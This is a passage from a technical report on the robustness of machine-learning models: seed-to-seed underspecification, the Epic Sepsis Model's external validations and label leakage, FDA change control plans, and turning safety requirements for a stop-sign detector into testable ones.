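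In an image-recognition experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. The stress tests came from ImageNet-C, which applies faults such as blur and pixelation to the same photographs. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the training pipeline constrained robustness to brightening much more tightly than robustness to pixelation.

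A repeat of the experiment used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million other images. The copies differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Much more data had improved accuracy, but the model was still underspecified.

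The retinal experiment used ten models that detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Their results were similar on familiar camera types but varied more than the ordinary test suggested on a type absent from the training data. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed visibly on the new one. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get a good or a poor model depending on an unrecorded random seed used in training.

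Another ten models classified skin conditions from photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy within estimated skin types varied more.

The health-record experiment predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients. A developer would want such a model to respond to the patient's physiology, but records also reflect how the hospital operates, such as the time of day and which laboratory tests doctors chose to order. D'Amour and colleagues altered these details and counted how often each of 15 models changed its decision about whether the patient was at risk. The models differed in how often they did so. They varied in seed and also in the type of recurrent cell, the unit that carries information from one time step to the next. Most of the spread came from the three cell types, so the experiment is weak evidence about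 the effect of seeds. It is still an example of underspecification, because the designs scored alike on ordinary data.

### Turning expectations into requirements

These experiments use three kinds of stress test, each checking something that developers commonly expect but don't write down. The thresholds in the last column are invented to show what a requirement might look like.

| Stress test | Example | Unwritten expectation | Possible requirement |
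|---|---|---|---|
| Results split by subgroup | Accuracy for each skin type | The model serves all patients about equally well | No skin type scores more than 3 points below the overall figure |
| Shifted data | Retinal photographs from a new camera | The model will survive a change of equipment | Sensitivity stays above 90% on a camera type absent from training |
| Paired inputs that differ in one respect | The same health record with a different time of day | The patient's condition drives the prediction | Changing the time alters no more than 1% of decisions |

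Splitting results by subgroup needs no new data, only a label for each person's group and enough people in every group. Testing on shifted data comes closest to actual use, but a drop in the score is not enough to identify the cause, since a new camera may come with a different clinic and different patients.

D'Amour and colleagues also used paired inputs to test 100 language models built on BERT, an early neural network for processing text. The inputs in each pair differed only in a word for a man or a woman, so any change in a model's answer about an occupation had to come from that word. The models relied on associations between gender and occupation to different degrees.

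The hard part of a paired test is deciding what should make no difference to the prediction. A blood test ordered at three in the morning may mean that a doctor is worried, and a model that ignored the hour would then lose useful information. Someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether this signal is legitimate and whether it would hold at another site. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) addresses this problem in a prostate cancer model by building clinicians' experience into the predictions, and examines the effect at different degrees of underspecification.

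### Does the spread exceed sampling noise?

Any finite test produces some spread between equally good models. If reruns make their errors independently on each of n images, the variance of their scores is

| (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) |

where εᵢ is the share of reruns that get image i wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, checked this formula by training the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. It predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points for fully trained networks, and he measured 0.149. The luckiest and unluckiest runs were 1.4 points apart, but the difference was almost entirely chance. When he split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

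This finding shows that the choice of seed makes little difference to a model's quality on test data that resembles the training data, so the retraining experiments can't be explained by some seeds simply producing better models. When the test data differed from the training data, however, Jordan found large real differences between runs, as D'Amour and colleagues had.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the spread that chance could cause in the pixelation result. ImageNet-C applies each fault to 50,000 photographs, and at an accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The observed 2.4 points is about 13 times as large. The dermatology result has no such margin. Its subgroups are smaller than the full test set, so chance alone would spread their scores more widely, and ten models give only a rough estimate of a spread. D'Amour and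 colleagues tested whether sample size could explain the wider spread on the new retinal camera and concluded that it could not easily do so.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a much larger effect. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. For 100 images per network, they then used a program to try to prove that changing each pixel by up to a fixed amount could not alter the network's answer. At one such amount, the proof succeeded for an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

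With 100 images, independent errors could account for a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the digit networks really did differ. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The standard deviations ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the size of change, but all except the highest were between 4.9 and 6.3, which is little more than chance would produce. When Le and Cao divided the 100 images into halves, networks that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For Mars the correlation fell as low as 0.311, which they found troubling. This is probably because most of the spread on Mars is noise, which would not carry over from one half of the images to the other.

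Le and Cao compare their spreads with the improvements in provable robustness, of up to 9.85 points, that 11 papers claimed without giving confidence intervals. The comparison is a fair warning but does not refute those papers. Le and Cao did not train their networks for robustness, and reruns of a method that does may agree more closely. Their proving program also stopped after five minutes per image, so a network may still be robust on an image without a proof.

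Differences between reruns matter whenever someone claims that one method beats another. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of papers on medical image classification had a more than 5% chance of having claimed a false improvement, but their estimate left out variation between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation in simulations and shows that a paper needs a larger measured advantage to support its claim.

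### Reruns of language models

Most of the recent evidence on language models comes from small ones, because few groups can afford to train a large one ten times. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 50 complete training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was largely stable, apart from two outlying runs. Scores for social bias did vary between seeds, but the paper attributes this to unreliable benchmarks. This weakens the BERT result, because a paired test can show a spread either when the models differ or when the test measures badly. A developer has to repeat the test with other sentences before attributing the spread to the pipeline.

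Agreement between separately trained models also depends on how common a word is. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models gave to each possible next word. The models converged early in training and then diverged, and only the larger ones later converged again. They converged faster and more reliably on frequent words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. An average score gives most weight to frequent words, so it can hide disagreement about rare ones.

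Models can also behave alike but work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked how repeated training runs of a 14-million-parameter model learned to identify the meaning of an ambiguous word from its sentence. The runs improved along very similar paths, but the components that mattered most were in different layers from run to run. This is harmless for a developer whose requirement is on behaviour, as long as the models also behave alike under stress, but it is a problem for an inspector who wants to check one model by looking for the mechanism found in another.

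Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat with different random seeds, and the results can differ widely. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy over five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed was best across tasks, including 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been ranking training recipes by single runs. When its researchers reran a recipe with only the seed changed, the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually report.

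Safety behaviour also varies with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tuned model became more harmful than the model it started from, whichever seed the researchers used, but the size of the increase was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned on one dataset scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, though some of that difference came from randomness in generating the answers. Because fine-tuning consistently increased harmfulness, a single run would have revealed the problem. To check a limit of, say, 0.75, a developer would have to test the particular model that goes into service.

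### Choosing a model by its stress tests

Once a team has a stress test, it can train many copies of a model with different random seeds and keep the one that does best. This makes the seed another setting to tune, with the same risk of overtuning. Le and Cao call the practice unsound, but their own results are less one-sided, because the digit network with the most proofs on one half of the images would very likely have done well on the other half too. Jordan found both outcomes when fine-tuning BERT. With the smaller version, keeping the best of many runs would only fit the validation data, while runs of the larger version differed in real quality, so choosing among them was worthwhile. A team can check whether its own choice is worthwhile by choosing a model on half of the stress data and scoring it on the other half.

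Splitting the data does not prevent overfitting to one type of fault. If the team adds pixelated photographs to the training set, the score on pixelated test images will probably rise on both halves, but the model may have learned to handle only pixelation. If the requirement was to cope with poor cameras in general, the team needs to test the model on faults that it never used in training or selection, or, better still, on images from a real camera made by another manufacturer.

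Selection also cannot produce a behaviour that none of the candidates has. If the ResNet-50 scores on heavily pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 copies would reach about 25%. None would meet a requirement of 50%, and training more copies would be a waste of time. The BiT copies averaged 55.5% on the same test, so in this case changing the network and its earlier training raised the score more than any choice of seed could. D'Amour and Heller likewise treat a measurable stress test as a starting point for changing the pipeline. They suggest using more varied training data, training first on a larger dataset, or building known causes into the model. They expect developers to revise the requirements repeatedly as the conditions of use change.

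Ordinary reruns may not show the full range of possible models, since they all use a training procedure with the same biases. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that trains several models together and forces each to rely on different features of the data. Standard training misses most of the features found this way. The number of models that can succeed under this constraint measures how underspecified the task is. Combining the best features improved results on shifted versions of existing benchmarks. But somebody still had to decide which features to trust, and the paper concludes that validation data from the same source as the training data cannot guide that choice without further assumptions.

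## The Epic Sepsis Model: a deployed predictor tested in other hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a learned model that warns hospital staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients do better when staff start antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems released the model in 2018 as part of its patient-record software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Like the kidney-injury models in the retraining experiments, the Epic model learned from records that reflect the staff's decisions as well as the patient's condition.

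### How Epic built it

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software recalculates every patient's score several times an hour and raises an alert when a score reaches the threshold the hospital has set.

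To train the model, Epic identified patients with sepsis by billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician who tested the model, objects to both choices. Hospitals bill differently. Clinicians also sometimes miss sepsis, so by using their interventions to mark the onset, Epic trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics, which could mark the onset, were also among the model's inputs.

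Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, called ROC AUC earlier, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Habib (2021) pointed out in an editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Epic had not published a validation study to support its figures.

### The external validation at Michigan

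External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that wasn't involved in building it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model this way at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A patient counted as having sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

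The AUC was 0.63. Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6, and the published counts at that threshold are enough to fill in the whole table by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts were still better than chance, since flagging the same number of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 460 cases.

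Many of the 843 were already getting antibiotics in time and needed no warning. Only 183 were not, so an alert might have helped in about one in 38 flagged hospitalisations.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects more than fragility, because the Michigan team changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the moment of onset at once. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. Other external tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and reached 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

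The model's performance also depends on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell from other problems in patients who are already very sick.

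### Counting only predictions made before clinicians acted

A warning that comes before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis can still be too late to be useful, because the doctor may have begun treatment hours earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked for this in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis) before the patient met the criteria.

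For each hospitalisation, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score that the model had reached by a given cut-off time. They compared three cut-offs:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

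The 0.87 includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, so it has no clinical meaning. When Kamran and colleagues left out everything after the first order, the model did no better than chance. They attribute much of the loss to label leakage, which occurs when an input reveals the answer in the test data but won't be available when someone needs the prediction. For example, an order for antibiotics can raise the score, and the evaluation then counts this as a correct prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

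Part of the loss occurs because records contain less information early in a stay. The median record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Since that model had no treatment inputs, perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall came from having to predict earlier. The rest is consistent with leakage, though two models at one hospital are not enough to determine the proportions.

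An AUC below 0.5 may also reflect how many scores each patient contributed, rather than a model that ranked patients backwards. A patient without sepsis who had none of the four orders contributed scores from the entire stay, often several days, while most patients with sepsis contributed scores from only the first few hours. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. The comparison is still fair for an alarm, which goes off the first time any score crosses the threshold.

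Hospitals wanted a model that would flag patients with sepsis before anyone suspected they had it. The Epic model could separate patients with sepsis from the rest once their whole record was available, and "predict sepsis" can describe either task. In the V-shaped process, the model could pass verification against Epic's definition and still fail validation, because Epic had not specified the task hospitals needed.

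### Epic's replies

In 2021 Epic responded that the Michigan researchers had used a low threshold, and that a higher one would give attending physicians and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said customers could see the model's formula and inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the model missed 67% of sepsis cases at that threshold. At a higher threshold the model would have missed more cases, and its AUC would have been the same because AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

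Two years later, another study found that the alerts came late. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers did. Both replies are reasonable on their own, but together they show a trade-off. Raising the threshold delays alerts and lowering it produces more false ones, so a hospital cannot fix both problems by choosing a different threshold.

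After the study by Kamran and colleagues, a spokesperson told Becker's that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). In one such study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die in the hospital fell by 44% after it introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta and colleagues doubt this figure because the study identified patients through billing codes. A hospital looking hard for sepsis will also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. Kamran and colleagues cite a different study in which patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner with the model.

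### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, in which each decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. Epic replaced the billing-code label with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Epic says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can train the new version on their own records.

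Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each had trained the model locally before switching it on. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at each site that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that threshold |
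|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same encounters, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version had a higher AUC at every site. This comparison measures progress better than comparing the new AUCs with the 0.63 reported in 2021, because the new studies also include people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to rank as low risk. Such visits made up 68% of encounters in Dutta and colleagues' data. The overall AUC there was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

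MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, leaving more patients without sepsis who could be flagged by mistake. Thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory.

The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model would have flagged early. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, which is a simple runtime check for inputs that the model can't handle. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so alerts at the chosen threshold would have given advance warning of about 42% of all cases there.

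The new version does much better on predictions made before clinicians act. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. The median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order. These figures may overstate the model's performance, because clinicians could see the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether a patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

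Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained the new version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in and around Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters. Counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC under Sepsis-3, but counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they removed predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis. The lactate result is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, since lactate was the most common first order in the study by Kamran and colleagues. However, a measure of precision rose in the same analysis, so the restriction probably changed the mix of patients as well as the timing of the scores.

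They also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Even the definition used to train the new model may mark the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model at Mass General Brigham gave a median warning of 3.4 hours. Eight written cases are a small basis for the comparison, but they suggest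 that an alert can come before the Sepsis-3 onset and still come after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

### Requirements that would have exposed the weakness

A functional requirement for the first version might have been that, before any clinician orders antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the model must alert staff to at least 60% of the adults who will develop sepsis, and at least one alert in five must be correct. The 60% and one-in-five thresholds are invented for illustration, as are the numbers in the table below. Before any of these orders, the model at Michigan caught 20% of cases, and one alert in 20 was correct.

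The robustness requirements then state where, for whom and under which definition this must hold:

| Condition | Possible requirement | Could Epic have known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction time | Removing all scores from after the first treatment order lowers the AUC by no more than 0.03 | Yes: antibiotics were an input, and a clinician's action defined the onset |
| Outcome definition | The AUC stays above 0.75 under each of three named definitions | Mostly: billing codes were a known weak point, but Sepsis-3 came later |
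| Site | The functional requirement holds at five hospitals that supplied no training data | Partly: Epic could have held out each of its three health systems in turn |
| Patient mix | The AUC stays above 0.70 in emergency, ward and intensive-care patients, and in patients with cancer | Mostly: Epic could have split its own data by group |
| Alert burden | No hospital gets more than four false alarms per true one at the threshold it will use | Yes, by arithmetic, for any assumed rate of sepsis |

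Epic could have tested the prediction time without data from a new hospital. In a stress test with paired records, it could have deleted the antibiotic order from a copy of a patient's record, kept the vital signs unchanged and measured how far the score dropped. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the fault, as with Thompson's circuit.

Developers can estimate how many false alerts are tolerable from a rough figure for how common sepsis is. If 70 of 1,000 hospitalisations involve sepsis, a model with 60% sensitivity catches 42 of them. For at least one alert in five to be right, the model can wrongly flag at most 168 of the other 930 patients, or 18%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests a PPV of 60% as a workable balance, which would allow only 28 false alerts, or 3%. In the four-site test, the new version wrongly flagged between 4% and 17% of patients without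 sepsis at 60% sensitivity. A developer who had done this calculation before training would have known that an AUC near 0.8 was unlikely to be enough.

Developers discover other conditions only once a model is in use. Epic could not have foreseen how each hospital's staff would respond to alerts, or that a pandemic would fill the wards two years after the release.

### Local validation and drift

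Local validation means testing the model on patients at the hospital that will use it. It directly accounts for the site and its patient mix, and it is the only way to choose a threshold when the right value may be 14 at one hospital and 37 at another. Habib wanted health systems to employ data scientists to do this, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues make local validation their main recommendation and note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without it.

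Mass General Brigham sensibly trained the model on its own records, ran it silently for more than five months and measured the results before deciding whether to show clinicians the scores. The four systems in the other study could not run both versions silently because their staff already depended on sepsis alerts. A hospital that skips the silent period at the start may be unable to run one later.

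A model that passes can still get worse as patients, equipment or habits change, which is called drift. To monitor for it, a hospital decides beforehand what drop in performance will trigger a review, then recalculates the model's performance at regular intervals. Dutta and colleagues computed the AUC for every week of their study and found no drift. This is mildly reassuring, but the study period was under six months and clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not have affected their behaviour.

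A hospital should track the number of alerts per day and the share that are correct, as well as the AUC. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work on the first version in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups. Tracking only the AUC would have missed the extra alerts.

Once clinicians respond to the alerts, the labels become unreliable. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops organ dysfunction, the alert will be recorded as a false alarm. If it leads to a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, it may be recorded as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues say there is no standard solution. Having physicians review a random sample of charts would help, but it would take staff time.

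### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A developer who significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again, which is awkward for a model that needs regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress provided for an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on using it for AI software in December 2024.

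The developer submits the plan with the application for the device. The plan must list the changes the developer intends to make and give a protocol for each one: which data the developer will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users. The plan must also assess the risks of the changes and explain how the protocol controls them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

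For a sepsis model, the plan could include yearly retraining at each hospital, provided that the AUC for predictions made before any treatment order stays above a fixed value. This would make robustness a condition of release. In 2022, Epic moved to a different kind of model with a different definition of sepsis, which would probably have been too large a change for such a plan.

The plan is optional, and it exists only for products that the FDA authorises as devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption fits a sepsis alarm poorly, because a nurse with minutes to act can't review the reasons for a score, even if the hospital's administrators can look up the formula. FDA guidance from 2022 therefore listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, and by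 2024 the agency had authorised a sepsis predictor from another company, Prenosis. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its position on some tools that give a single recommendation.

Neither of the 2026 validation studies mentions an FDA authorisation for Epic's model, which hospitals receive as part of their record software. If it has none, no change control plan applies to it, and local validation and drift monitoring happen only where a hospital is willing to pay for them. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

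## A stop-sign detector: from a road hazard to testable requirements

Researchers at the University of York have worked out a route from a hazard to requirements that a developer can test. Their method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), builds the safety case for a learned component in six stages, covering its role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain the method using a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The first two stages produce five requirements:

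| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| SR1 | The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | The probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame |
| SR3 | The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| MLR1 | The mean average precision in detecting a stop sign is at least 0.90 |
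| MLR2 | MLR1 holds over a table of weather, lighting and sign conditions |

The first three are safety requirements that would apply to any technology. The last two restate them for a machine-learning developer. In this report's terms, MLR2 is the robustness requirement and the others are functional requirements.

### From missed signs to missed frames

The detector receives frames from a video camera, draws a box around each object and labels it. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that isn't there, the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. If it puts a real sign in the wrong place, a car on a motorway may stop for a sign that applies only to the exit.

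To set a limit on misses, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting with the number of signs that a careful and competent human driver would miss in 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will meet over those miles to get the acceptable probability of missing one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the rule by which the car's software combines detections to work out how many frames must show the sign. They derive the distance at which the car must detect the sign from its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

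Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but don't give the figures behind the 95% and the 80 metres. Ignoring any delay before it brakes, a car slowing at a gentle 3 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 79 km/h and 129 metres from 100 km/h. SR1 therefore contains an unstated speed limit, which belongs in the operational design domain (ODD).

The step from signs to frames is riskier, because a branch across the sign, low sun or faded paint will usually affect many frames in a row. Suppose the target is one missed sign in 100,000 miles, and the car meets 500 signs every 1,000 miles. It can then miss at most one sign in 50,000. If misses in successive frames were independent, a 5% miss rate per frame would easily be good enough, since four misses in a row would occur once in 160,000 attempts. At the opposite extreme, the detector finds 95% of signs in every frame and never finds the rest.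 Its miss rate over all frames is still 5%, but the car misses 25 signs every 1,000 miles.

SR1 rules this out if "any stop sign" means that the 95% applies to each sign separately. At a steady speed, the permitted misses would then cover only 4 metres of each 80-metre approach. But the wording also allows a tester to pool the frames from all signs, which makes the requirement much weaker.

SR2 has the same problem. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate allows 1,080 false detections an hour. If the car reacts only to three detections in a row, and the errors are independent, it will stop for a false sign about once every nine hours. But the errors may not be independent, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign could cause false detections for several seconds.

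### What one averaged metric hides

In stage two, the engineers translate the safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. Recall is the share of real signs the detector finds (called sensitivity in the sepsis studies), and precision is the share of its reports that are correct (called positive predictive value there).

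A detected box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The detector also gives each box a confidence. A tester lowers the confidence cut-off step by step and plots precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision. Mean average precision averages this area over types of object, or sometimes over several IoU thresholds.

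Two very different detectors can both score 0.90. Suppose the test set has 10,000 frames, half of them with one stop sign, and Detector B's false reports are spread evenly through its confidence ranking:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs found, out of 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| False signs in the 5,000 empty frames | 0 | 555 |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SR1 (95% found) | Fails, at 90% | Passes |
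| SR2 (under 1% false) | Passes | Fails, at 11% |

Both detectors meet MLR1, and each breaks a safety requirement that MLR1 was supposed to cover. Detector B's result also depends on the test set. If only one frame in 100 contained a sign, the same precision would mean about 11 false signs in 9,900 empty frames, and Detector B would pass SR2. Average precision also combines results across every confidence cut-off, while the car will use only one.

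The link to SR3 is weaker still, because IoU compares areas in an image and SR3 is in metres. A stop sign is roughly 0.75 metres wide, so a box shifted sideways by 1.2 metres would not overlap the true one, and its IoU would be zero. But a box can pass an IoU test despite a large error in distance along the road. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, a sign 80 metres away that seems to be 113 metres away has a box with half the correct area. Its IoU is 0.5, a common pass mark, although the position is wrong by 33 metres. Another sensor could correct the distance, but testing against MLR1 would not show that the car needed one.

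Paterson and colleagues want developers to justify the 0.90 by showing that boxes poor enough to fail the mean average precision requirement also violate SR3. But the safety argument depends on the reverse, that any result that violates SR3 also violates MLR1. Otherwise, a detector can pass MLR1 and still misplace signs.

They do say that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance, and AMLAS requires engineers to validate the translated requirements. Domain experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector meets them exactly. A simulation that concentrated all the permitted misses on one sign in 20 would expose the weakness in SR1. The simplest way to fix MLR1 is to test recall, false signs per frame and position error separately, all at the confidence cut-off that the car will use.

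### Three readings of MLR2

MLR2 requires the same mean average precision over these conditions:

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

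The wording can be read in three ways. Under the first, a tester could pool images from all the conditions and calculate one recall score, which would hide failures in rare conditions. If heavy fog made up 2% of the images, a detector that found no signs in fog and 92% of signs elsewhere would still have an overall recall of 90%.

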